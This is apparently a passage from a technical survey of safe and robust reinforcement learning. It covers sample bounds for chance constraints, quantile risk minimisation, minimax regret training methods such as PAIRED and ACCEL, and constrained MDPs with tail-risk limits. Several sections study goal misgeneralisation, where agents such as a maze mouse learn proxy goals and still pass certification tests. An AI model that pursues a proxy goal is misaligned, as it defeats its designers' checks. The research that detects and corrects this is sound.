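Tail averages also depend on few samples. With 100 sampled models and q = 0.10, only ten determine a policy's CVaR. If world C has probability 0.02, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 is world C. In a simulation of chemotherapy decisions, Lobo and colleagues found that putting more weight on CVaR raised the tail return on the models used for planning, but not consistently on new ones.

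### How many test environments are enough

Designers can check a chance constraint without knowing the probabilities if they can draw environments from the right distribution. Suppose they have a finished policy and test it in N independently drawn environments, where failure means breaking the safety limit. If the true failure rate is above ε, the chance of seeing no failures at all is less than

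(1 − ε)^N

The designers want this chance to be at most β, so that an unsafe policy would rarely pass. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

For a failure rate of 5% and 99% confidence (ε = 0.05, β = 0.01), the policy must pass in 90 environments. For a failure rate of 0.1% it must pass in 4,603, and for one in a million, about 4.6 million. The number doesn't depend on the size of the building or of the neural network. Designers can plan in advance to allow one failure, but at the 5% level they then need 130 environments instead of 90.

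The 99% means that a policy with a failure rate above 5% would pass the test less than 1% of the time. The probability that a passing policy is safe is a different quantity, because it also depends on how many unsafe policies the designers submit for testing.

The calculation also assumes that the designers chose the policy before they drew the environments. If they try many policies on the same 90 environments and keep one that passes, it may have passed by luck. To cover K policies, they can replace β with β/K. The earlier process with 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion policies, and covering them all takes 631 environments at the 5% level. The number of environments grows slowly, with the logarithm of K.

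### Designing a policy from the samples

Policies with continuous settings cannot be counted this way. The control engineers Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed the scenario approach for such cases in the 2000s. Engineers draw N environments and optimise the design's performance, subject to the design meeting its limit in all of them.

The guarantee applies to convex problems, in which any blend of two designs that are acceptable in an environment is also acceptable there. If the design has d adjustable numbers, at most d of the sampled environments determine the optimum, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. This limits how closely the design can fit the sample. A later, sharper version of the theorem requires N to be large enough that the probability of an event with probability ε occurring fewer than d times in N draws is at most β. At the 5% level with 99%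 confidence (ε = 0.05, β = 0.01), this takes 90 environments for one adjustable number, 130 for two and about 370 for ten.

The case with one adjustable number bounds the quantile score of a finished policy. Suppose a robot's lowest return in 90 sampled hospitals is 12. The designers can then be 99% confident that it would return at least 12 in at least 95% of hospitals from the same distribution.

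A neural network has far too many parameters for this theorem, and its training problem isn't convex. Its designers can still train it on one sample of environments and test the finished policy on a fresh sample, in which case the simpler formula applies.

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2022) adapts the scenario approach to parametric Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities depend on unknown quantities such as wind speed. The method draws values for these quantities, solves the process for each draw, and bounds the probability that a new draw meets a requirement. Several thousand draws gave tight bounds, and the number needed did not depend on the number of states or unknown quantities. But each draw can have its own best policy, so the result doesn't certify one policy for all of them. *Certifiably Robust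 Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) addresses that problem. Its method uses recorded runs to learn a range for the transition probabilities of each sampled environment, then gives one guarantee that covers both the errors in those ranges and the limited number of environments.

### Quantiles in supervised learning

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) applies the quantile rule to classifiers that must work on data from new sources. The method measures the classifier's loss in each training environment, fits a smooth distribution to those losses, and adjusts the classifier to lower a chosen quantile of that distribution.

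One test used photographs of wild animals from 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras, treating each camera as a separate environment. Ordinary training gave an average loss of 1.31 and a 99th percentile of 4.99 across the test cameras. Minimising the 99th percentile in training lowered these to 0.99 and 3.44. Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss, did worse than ordinary training on both measures, with 1.73 and 5.29. In a test on molecules, the quantile method cut the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16 but raised the average loss slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053.

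With few environments, the method depends heavily on the fitted curve. Eastwood and colleagues trained a classifier to sort handwritten digits into low and high, using two training sets in which the digit's colour predicted the correct label 80% and 90% of the time. Its shape predicted the correct label 75% of the time. In the test set, colour did so only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 27.9% accuracy. The quantile method, applied after a period of ordinary training, reached 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a classifier trained without colour.

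Two losses are too few to estimate a 99th percentile directly, so the method extrapolates from the gap between them. Pushing the quantile towards its extreme penalises any difference in loss between the two sets, and the classifier can remove that difference by ignoring colour. If colour had predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in both sets, the losses would have been equal and the method would not have favoured shape. On five benchmarks with four to six environments each, the method's average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.6% for the best competing method.

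Later work has moved the choice of quantile from training to deployment. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) trains one model for a range of attitudes to risk, so that the person using it, such as a doctor, can choose how cautious it should be.

### Where the probabilities come from

A statement such as "safe with probability 95%" refers to a particular distribution over environments. Eastwood and colleagues assume that the training and test environments come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that this may not hold for their test cameras. If no environment is more than four times as likely in deployment as in testing, a failure rate of 5% can rise to at most 20%. No such limit applies if deployment includes environments that never appear in testing.

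A posterior has the same weakness where data are missing. For a ramp that the robot has never tried, the posterior is just the prior. If the designers consider every probability of slipping equally likely, the 95% limit on that probability is 0.95. If they instead treat the robot's trouble-free crossings of level floors as equivalent to 100 safe crossings of the ramp, the limit is about 0.03. With a loss of 200 points for a slip, the expected loss per crossing at the limit is 190 points under the first prior and about 6 under the second, and both calculations are correct.

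Designers can avoid committing to an exact prior. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, start from a series of nested sets, each with its own confidence level, and consider every distribution that fits them. Suppose the hospital's designers will say only that world A has a probability of at least 0.80, and worlds A and B together at least 0.95. Under the least favourable prior that fits these limits, Fast averages 79 and Careful 73.5. If the designers lower the 0.95 limit to 0.90, Fast drops to 66 and Careful to 69, so the choice switches from Fast to Careful. They need to defend two lower limits instead of three exact probabilities, but the ramp's share is still a judgement.

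The coin-seeking agent shows that a certificate can be valid even when an agent has learned the wrong goal. Suppose its designers test it in 4,603 new levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and it collects the coin every time. They can have 99% confidence that it will fail in at most one such level in a thousand. An agent that has learned only to run to the right could pass the same test.

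## Minimax regret and goal misgeneralisation

To show that an agent has learned only to run to the right, designers need levels where doing so fails, and they may not know in advance which levels those are. Following the minimax regret rule, an algorithm can search for environments where the agent gets much less reward than another policy could, then train the agent there.

### Low return and high regret

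The worst-case rule also concentrates on environments where the agent does badly, but it doesn't distinguish those where only the agent's policy fails from those where every policy would fail. Suppose the hospital robot's designers add a fourth world, in which a power cut gives every policy a return of −300. Fast, Careful and Idle now have the same lowest return, so the worst-case rule cannot choose between them. Their regret in the new world is 0, because no policy could do better there. Their largest regrets are still 200, 20 and 100, so the minimax regret rule still selects Careful.

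The same thing happened when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their cheese-seeking mouse on the mazes where its return was lowest. In some mazes the walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so no policy earns anything. These made up about 18% of the mazes that the generator produced with the cheese in its usual corner, but in most runs they made up about 80% of the collection that the mouse trained on. The mouse did badly even with the cheese in its usual corner, probably because it almost never received a reward to learn from.

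Minimax regret can also have an advantage over averaging when tasks have a clear line between success and failure. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret will select a policy that does so. They assume that returns differ less among successes, and among failures, than the gap between the two groups. A policy that succeeds wherever possible therefore always has regret smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret at least as large as the gap.

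For example, suppose one policy earns a reward of 80 in each of ten equally likely worlds, and the only alternative earns 100 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth. Averaging selects the second policy, because its average reward is 90 and the first policy's is 80. Minimax regret selects the first, because its regret is at most 20, whereas the second policy's regret is 80 in the tenth world.

### Training against an adversary

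Dennis and colleagues turned the rule into a training method that they call unsupervised environment design. The designers supply a simulator with adjustable features, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses the settings. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains three networks. The adversary builds environments, the protagonist is the agent that the designers want to use, and the antagonist is a second agent that gives an idea of what is achievable. Each round has four steps:

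1. The adversary builds an environment, for instance by placing the agent, the goal and the walls of a maze one at a time.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

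If the adversary builds an impossible maze, both agents score zero and the adversary earns nothing. When the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary earns most from the easiest mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

In two difficult hand-designed mazes, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against an adversary that minimised their return reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained with domain randomisation never reached it. In another test, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers removed the limits on its strength, the return-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED kept the task solvable.

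The protagonist in this scheme still maximises an average, but the adversary chooses the distribution. In the hospital, an adversary could split training equally between worlds A and C. Fast would then average −50, Careful 30 and Idle 0, so training would favour Careful. Careful has a regret of 20 in both of these worlds and none in world B, so the adversary cannot raise its regret by changing the mixture. Neither side gains by changing its own choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

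Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist are making their best joint response, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. They acknowledge that training several networks against each other may not converge. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) say they think convergence is unlikely because neural networks make the problem irregular for both sides. In their method, the adversary learns only a probability for each level in a finite list, and a bonus for spreading probability widely stops it settling on a single level. They prove that if the adversary learns much faster than the agent, the procedure approaches a point where neither side can improve by small steps.

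That is a weaker condition than having the lowest possible maximum regret, and it does not rule out an agent that has learned a proxy goal. Monette and colleagues also dropped some of the proof's assumptions in practice because they made performance worse. Their method beat earlier ones in two of three test environments.

### Two theorems about proxy goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call an environment non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Training there does not correct an agent that pursues the proxy goal optimally. An environment is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return on the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible.

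In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of C-distinguishing environments rises from α in training to β in deployment. The remaining environments are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so both theorems allow a tolerance ε. The first concerns averaging and assumes returns between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

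- comes within ε of the best average return in training,
- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
- falls more than β × C short of the best average return on the intended goal in deployment.

The proof constructs a policy that follows a proxy-optimal policy losing more than C in each distinguishing environment. Everywhere else it follows any proxy-optimal policy, which is also optimal for the intended goal there. Distinguishing environments make up a share α of training, and the policy can lose at most 1 in each, so its average training loss is no more than α. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of environments.

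Suppose 2% of training environments are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.05, and a policy that pursues the proxy loses 0.8 of a possible 1 in each distinguishing environment. Its average loss in training is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, well within the tolerance. If 90% of deployment environments are distinguishing, its average loss there is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Under the second theorem, a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the minimum has an average return within ε of the best possible, for any distribution over the candidate set. The policy in this theorem can observe which environment it is in, so some policy is optimal in all of them and the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every environment, and so at most ε on average. In the example, the proxy-pursuing policy has a regret of 0.8 wherever the goals conflict. This exceeds 0.05, so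 the policy is ruled out however rare those environments are.

Conversely, any policy within ε of the best under every possible distribution must be an approximate minimax regret policy. Even if the adversary is imperfect, the policy comes within ε + η of the best return as long as the adversary always finds a distribution whose regret is within η of the largest. In the example, an η of 0.1 would raise the permitted loss from 0.05 to 0.15.

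Using the same ε for both makes the comparison uneven, because it is a much stricter requirement under minimax regret. With a tolerance of 0.05, a policy can lose 0.8 in one environment in fifty and still be acceptable under averaging, whereas minimax regret allows a loss of at most 0.05 in any environment. Averaging would exclude the proxy-pursuing policy if training came within less than 0.016 of the optimum. But if only one training environment in a million were distinguishing, the tolerance would have to be below 0.0000008, which is far too small for noisy training on a sample of environments.

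The first theorem shows only that a misgeneralising policy can count as near-optimal. Whether training finds that policy or a better one depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not model. The second theorem assumes that training has kept regret low everywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see what real training methods do.

### Three maze tasks

They built three tasks for the mouse on a 13 by 13 grid with randomly placed walls.

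| Task | Source of reward | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share at which domain randomisation stopped misgeneralising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the top-left corner | Cheese can be anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese and dish usually apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, which uses up keys | Collecting keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

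In the dish task, touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first can no longer get the cheese. In Keys and Chests, ordinary levels have too few keys to open every chest, so collecting every key makes sense. When there are ten keys and three chests, a mouse that still collects every key makes long detours for keys it cannot use.

The share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as comparisons. The researchers compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, both of which replace PAIRED's adversary network with a stored collection of 4,096 levels.

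Prioritised level replay draws new levels from the training distribution, estimates the mouse's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret. The mouse trains only on the stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to levels it has just trained on, and keeps the changed versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point. They couldn't move the cheese relative to its corner or dish, or change the number of keys and chests, so ACCEL could make variants of distinguishing levels but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

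The methods also need an estimate of how well the mouse could have done. One estimator subtracts the mouse's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved in that level. The other calculates the best possible return exactly, from the shortest path to the cheese or, in Keys and Chests, by checking 21,600 possible orders of collection. This exact calculation gives an idea of what better estimators could achieve.

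In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomisation needed about 10% distinguishing levels to find the cheese reliably, while all the regret-based methods did so with 1%, and some with less. The mice that failed did well in ordinary levels and still navigated well in distinguishing ones, where they reached the corner or the dish, or picked up more keys than they could use.

ACCEL with exact regret remained robust in all three tasks at every positive rate tested, including one in 100,000. With the settings used, a run in either cheese task would have drawn about 1.5 million new levels, of which only about 15 would have been distinguishing at that rate. Once such a level was in the collection, ACCEL could make many variants of it. At a rate of one in a million, about a fifth of runs would have drawn no distinguishing levels.

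ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in Keys and Chests when it used estimated regret. Suppose a mouse could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, which is also its current average. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but its estimated regret is 0. A mouse rarely does well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low in exactly the levels the adversary needed to select. The adversary no longer selected distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the training distribution. ACCEL may then have worsened the problem by filling its collection with modified copies of the wrong levels.

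The regret-based methods are slower than domain randomisation because they spend time testing levels that the mouse doesn't train on. A run on the cheese tasks took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomisation. In the dish task, training longer with domain randomisation eventually fixed the misgeneralisation when one level in a thousand was distinguishing. At lower rates, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

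The thresholds in the table also depend on how the input encodes the maze. The researchers made the dish conspicuous by repeating its position in six layers of the input, while the cheese had only one. When the dish also had one layer, every method, including domain randomisation, was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding more dish layers made domain randomisation much more likely to misgeneralise but made little difference to the regret-based methods. So a rate of 1% or 10% is not a general requirement, and 2% was enough in CoinRun. Designers who don't know which features are conspicuous to their network cannot look up the rate they need.

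### Estimating regret

Designers can calculate the best possible return in a small maze, but in most tasks they have to estimate regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested the two most common estimates. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return achieved in a level and subtracts the critic's predictions. Positive value loss measures how much better the agent did than the critic predicted. They applied both to 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from levels that the agent never solved to levels that it always solved.

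The first estimate rose slightly with the agent's success rate, when it should have fallen. The second was so noisy that it prioritised many levels the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the estimates fail because the critic has difficulty predicting returns when the robot sees only its immediate surroundings. Where they could compute true regret, training on it worked well.

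They propose replacing regret with what they call learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability p, the score is

p × (1 − p)

A level's score is highest when the agent's success rate p is 0.5, and zero if the agent always or never solves the level. The method regularly tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest scores, and mixes them with random levels for training. It beat domain randomisation, prioritised level replay and ACCEL in four environments. The evaluation, which used a version of CVaR, ran each agent on 10,000 solvable levels, selected the small percentage where it did worst, then reran it on those levels so that bad luck in the first runs would not distort the result.

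Learnability may be poor at identifying levels that expose proxy goals, however. Suppose a mouse always heads for the corner and, when the cheese is elsewhere, reaches it by accident 1% of the time. Ignoring discounting, its regret in such a level is 0.99, compared with 0.5 in a level that it solves half the time. But the learnability scores are 0.0099 and 0.25, so the method would favour the half-solved level. If the mouse never reached the cheese, the score would be zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

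PAIRED's antagonist doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty, because it has to reach the cheese itself to show that the cheese is reachable. If both agents have learned to run to the corner, they earn the same return and the estimated regret is zero.

The hardest levels create a similar problem even without a proxy goal. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) uses mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route. An agent that has never opened the door gets neither a high return nor a higher return than it expected, so the two common regret estimates give these mazes low scores.

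Their alternative estimates regret by taking the highest total, at any point in a run, of the reward so far and the critic's prediction of future reward, then subtracting the agent's actual return. If the critic is accurate and the environment is deterministic, some policy can reach this highest total, so the difference never overstates the regret. The new estimate improved every method that Mead and colleagues tried. They also built a generator that creates each part of a level only when the agent is about to see it, and combining it with the new estimate worked especially well in large mazes.

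This estimate might suit goal misgeneralisation, though Mead and colleagues did not test that. If a mouse's critic predicts a reward in the corner, the actual reward should fall short of that prediction when the mouse gets there and the cheese is elsewhere. But an over-optimistic critic also gives high scores to impossible levels, so the method assigns zero to any level the agent has never solved. This rule would also exclude the cheese levels that a mouse always fails because it goes to the corner.

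*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this confusion between impossible levels and unsolved ones. It argues that learnability is zero for difficult levels that are still feasible, and trains a separate classifier to predict whether a level is feasible. *TRACED* (2025) addresses a different source of error, the agent's poor predictions of what will happen next. It adds a measure of this prediction error to positive value loss and proves that, with the right weight, the combination has a tighter bound on its worst-case error.

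### When the agent cannot tell which environment it is in

In the three maze tasks, the mouse sees the whole grid, including the cheese, so it can in principle act optimally in every level. The hospital robot can't see whether the ramp is slippery. If it knew which world it was in, it would use Fast in world A, Careful in B and Idle in C, and have no regret in any of them. Without knowing, it does best with Careful, which has the smallest maximum regret of the three policies, 20. Choosing between the policies at random doesn't reduce this.

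Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. The policy comes within ε + g of the best average return in deployment, where

g = (lowest possible maximum regret) − (lowest possible average regret in deployment)

Both quantities are calculated over the policies that the agent can actually follow. If the designers' probabilities for the three worlds are right, the lowest average regret is 4.8, from Fast, so g is 15.2, and Careful's average return is 13.6 lower than Fast's. If every hospital is like world A, g is 20, and Careful falls short by exactly that amount. The guarantee then allows a large loss even with perfect training, on a scale where the best possible return is 100.

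The leftover regret can also stop an agent from learning. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, illustrate this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. Its best policy is to flip a coin, which gives an average return of 0 and a regret of 1 in each maze. The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9, so the regret there is at most 0.9.

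A perfect adversary will therefore present each T-maze half the time and never present an ordinary maze, even though the agent has nothing more to learn from the T-mazes. The agent can wander aimlessly in every ordinary maze and still satisfy the minimax regret rule, because its largest regret is 1 whether or not it learns to solve them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

Their remedy applies minimax regret repeatedly. After finding a minimax regret policy, the algorithm fixes the agent's behaviour for everything it could observe in the environments the adversary chose. It then sets those environments aside and minimises the largest regret over the rest, repeating until none are left. They prove that each round preserves the original guarantee and never raises the largest regret among the remaining environments.

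The test was a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The agent wins or loses 1 point in levels where it is shown the correct lever, and 10 points in levels where it has to guess. A random guess has an expected return of about −9.7, compared with a best possible return of 10, so its regret is almost 20. Regret in a level with the answer shown cannot exceed 2. Prioritised level replay with exact regret therefore trained the agent almost entirely on guessing levels, and the agent failed even when it could see the answer. An agent trained with the refined method guessed equally well and always pulled the correct lever when it was shown.

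The same difference appeared with simulated walking robots, which sometimes had to make a high-stakes guess instead of walking. The refined method achieved an average return of 257 with a four-legged robot, compared with −50 for standard replay, and 344 with a two-legged robot, compared with 126.

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce the problem, and they say it has not been major in many earlier benchmarks. Often a single policy could do well in every level, and inaccurate regret estimates may also have kept adversaries from settling on hopeless levels. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. The refined method also requires checking whether a series of observations could have occurred in the environments it has set aside. The researchers could compute this exactly, but designers of larger systems usually couldn't.

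The refinement helps only if the agent can tell the remaining environments from the earlier ones. It could teach the hospital robot to do well in a building with visibly crowded corridors, even if most of the robot's regret came from ramps. It would not remove the regret of 20 that comes from worlds A and C looking the same.

### Environments that the adversary cannot build

In the main maze experiments, the regret-based methods failed when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels, since neither sampling nor the permitted edits could produce one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the balance of keys and chests. With exact regret, this version prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels. The designers had to make the position of the cheese adjustable, but they did not have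 to identify the proxy goal. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a simulator with settings for the slope and polish of the floor.

Limited variation in the training levels can sometimes be enough to teach the intended goal. In another experiment, the cheese in distinguishing levels appeared only within a square around the usual corner during training, but could be anywhere in the maze during testing. Domain randomisation did poorly whatever the size of the square. The regret-based methods oversampled the distinguishing levels, and in some cases the mouse learned to find cheese across the whole grid.

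Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a stronger adversary will be better at finding or creating rare environments with high regret. This would help with rare combinations of features that the simulator already contains, but not with features it lacks. The extra training would also reinforce the intended goal only if the reward were correct in those rare environments.

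## Averaging reward while limiting harm

Most of the rules so far score a policy by a single number, so a hospital that uses them has to decide how many deliveries are worth one injury. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. Each step has a reward and a separate safety cost, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The designers set a cap h on the expected total cost H(π) and look for the best return within it:

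maximise J(π) subject to H(π) ≤ h

J and H both vary across the candidate environments, and the designers can use a different rule to aggregate each. They might average the reward, because a slow week of deliveries is tolerable, but require the cap to hold even in unlikely environments.

### The robot with a cap on accidents

Suppose the hospital robot's policies have these chances of causing an accident during a run:

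| Policy | World A (0.90) | World B (0.08) | World C (0.02) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0117 |
| Careful | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.0016 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hospital sets a cap of 0.02. In the next table, the designers average the reward using the returns from the original example, and only the rule for harm changes.

| Rule for harm | Policies within the cap | Best average return among them |
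|---|---|---|
| Average over the worlds | Fast, Careful, Idle | Fast, 90.8 |
| Chance constraint, 95% | Fast, Careful, Idle | Fast, 90.8 |
| CVaR over the worlds, q = 0.10 | Careful, Idle | Careful, 77.2 |
| Chance constraint, 99% | Idle | Idle, 0 |
| Worst case | Idle | Idle, 0 |

Fast passes the first two tests even though half its runs in world C end in an accident. Careful's accident rate there is a tenth of Fast's but still exceeds the cap, so the 99% constraint rejects both. CVaR distinguishes them, because the accident rate over the worst tenth of probability is 0.108 for Fast and 0.0116 for Careful.

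Designers can also meet a cap by choosing between policies at random before each run. If the robot uses Careful in 40% of runs and stays in its dock in the rest, its accident rate in world C is exactly 0.02. This mixture passes the worst-case test with an average return of 30.9, so the robot doesn't always have to stay idle to pass.

Many algorithms handle the cap by putting a price λ on harm. They look for the policy with the highest value of

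J(π) − λ × (H(π) − h)

and raise the price when harm exceeds the cap, or lower it when there is room to spare. Suppose the hospital averages harm over the worlds and tightens the cap to 0.005. Fast is now too dangerous, while Careful uses only a third of the allowance. The best mixture uses Fast for about a third of runs. The matching price is about 1,350 points per accident, at which Fast and Careful score the same. The designers chose the cap, and the price followed from it.

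### Bad runs in a known environment

A policy can meet a cap on expected cost and still have bad runs, even when the designers know the environment. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but the cost in the worst tenth of its runs is four times the budget.

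They tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with that budget. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the ordinary limit on average cost. One algorithm met that limit on the easiest task, with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139, and it collected about a ninth as much reward as the best algorithms.

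The obvious remedy is to limit the CVaR of the cost, meaning its average over the worst fraction q of runs. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) trains a network to predict the whole distribution of future cost and penalises actions by the average of its upper tail. The algorithm increases the penalty for harm when the worst recent runs exceed the budget. It had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 benchmark tasks, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that these are average costs, not tail costs.

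Estimates of the tail also become less reliable as the tail gets smaller. If δ is the typical (root mean square) error in the network's predicted quantiles, Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR is at most δ/√q. Suppose δ is 5 and the network predicts that a policy just meets a budget of 25. The true average over the worst 10% could then be as high as 41, and over the worst 1% as high as 75.

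Some tasks may not allow a safe tail without giving up the reward. Tetteh and Fleming examined 38 training runs with four kinds of stricter limit, including CVaR limits, on navigation tasks crowded with hazards. As the limits tightened, the return fell towards zero while the tail stayed far above the budget. But on two simulated running tasks, several methods, including ordinary training with a smaller budget for average cost, brought the tail within budget and kept the return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. In the navigation tasks, the hazards may lie where the robot needs to go.

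*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to individual steps instead of whole runs. Suppose a robot has ten collisions over ten runs of 100 steps. If they all happen in one run, the worst tenth of runs averages ten collisions, but if each run has one, it averages one. The worst tenth of steps averages 0.1 collisions either way, so a limit on steps doesn't distinguish the two cases, but it makes the problem easier to solve. Lee and colleagues prove that replacing the limits with penalties for harm gives the exact answer under a condition that requires some policies to stay strictly within the limits. They note that nobody had shown this for earlier methods that limit the CVaR of whole runs.

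These limits cover only bad luck within one environment. In world A, Fast has an accident in one run in a thousand, so the accident rate in its worst tenth of runs is 0.01, which is within the hospital's cap. But its accident rate in world C is 0.5.

### Two worst cases at once

A robust constrained Markov decision process applies the worst-case rule to both quantities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives the usual definition, which in the notation used here is

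max over π of min over e of J(π, e), subject to max over e of H(π, e) ≤ h

The two worst cases may be different environments. Suppose the designers add a world in which the lifts are broken. The robot delivers nothing there, but it also meets nobody. Careful could have its lowest return in that world, while its highest accident rate would still be in world C.

With one known environment, the usual method is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward at every step, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process that standard methods can solve. This fails in the robust version because the return comes from one environment and the harm from another, so no single process contains both. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with only two candidate environments, in which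 changing an action improves the objective in one and increases harm in the other. The two effects cancel, so a method that improves the policy in small steps stops at the current policy, although a much better one exists.

Their alternative keeps the two quantities separate. It sets a target for the objective and measures how far the policy misses the target and how far it exceeds the cap. At each step it reduces the larger of the two, and an outer loop searches for the best achievable target. Kitamura and colleagues originally presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy, but later published an erratum withdrawing the guarantee because of a mistake in the proof.

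*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard. This is true even for rectangular sets, where robust planning without constraints is easy.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removes the outer loop. Its algorithm compares the largest violation of a limit with the main objective divided by a large constant, then takes a step to reduce whichever is greater. While the policy breaks a limit, the steps mostly reduce harm, and once the policy is safe, they improve performance. On four small problems with a discount factor of 0.9, the algorithm ran about two to four times as fast as Kitamura and colleagues' method.

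Ganguly and colleagues also state a guarantee that, if the best policy meets every limit by a known margin ξ, their algorithm finds a safe policy within ε of the best after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ξ²ε²). With a rectangular set, each step takes little compute, so the algorithm would efficiently solve a problem that the later work found to be NP-hard in general. The two results are compatible only if the assumed margin excludes the hard cases. Until someone proves that it does, designers have better reason to trust the measured speed than the guarantee.

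### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Designers can average the reward and be pessimistic only about harm, which avoids one of the two worst cases. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots that train entirely in simulation and must be safe the first time they run in the real world. It extends domain randomisation. The simplest extension would maximise the average reward over the simulated environments and cap the average cost, but the cost in reality may be higher than in any simulator.

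An error of 0.05 in the simulators' transition probabilities can be enough to cause this. Suppose a robot moves from the starting state either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to one that gives neither. In every simulator, the first action leads to the costly state with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.50, but the real probabilities are 0.60 and 0.55. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected total cost is nine times the probability of reaching the costly state. If the cap is 4.95, both actions meet it in simulation, and domain randomisation selects the first because it earns more reward. The first action's real cost is 5.4, which exceeds the cap, while the second's is 4.95, which meets it. Sampling the simulators in different proportions would not change the choice, because they all contain the same error.

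As and colleagues first bound how large such an error can be:

real cost ≤ average over simulators of [ simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × D ]

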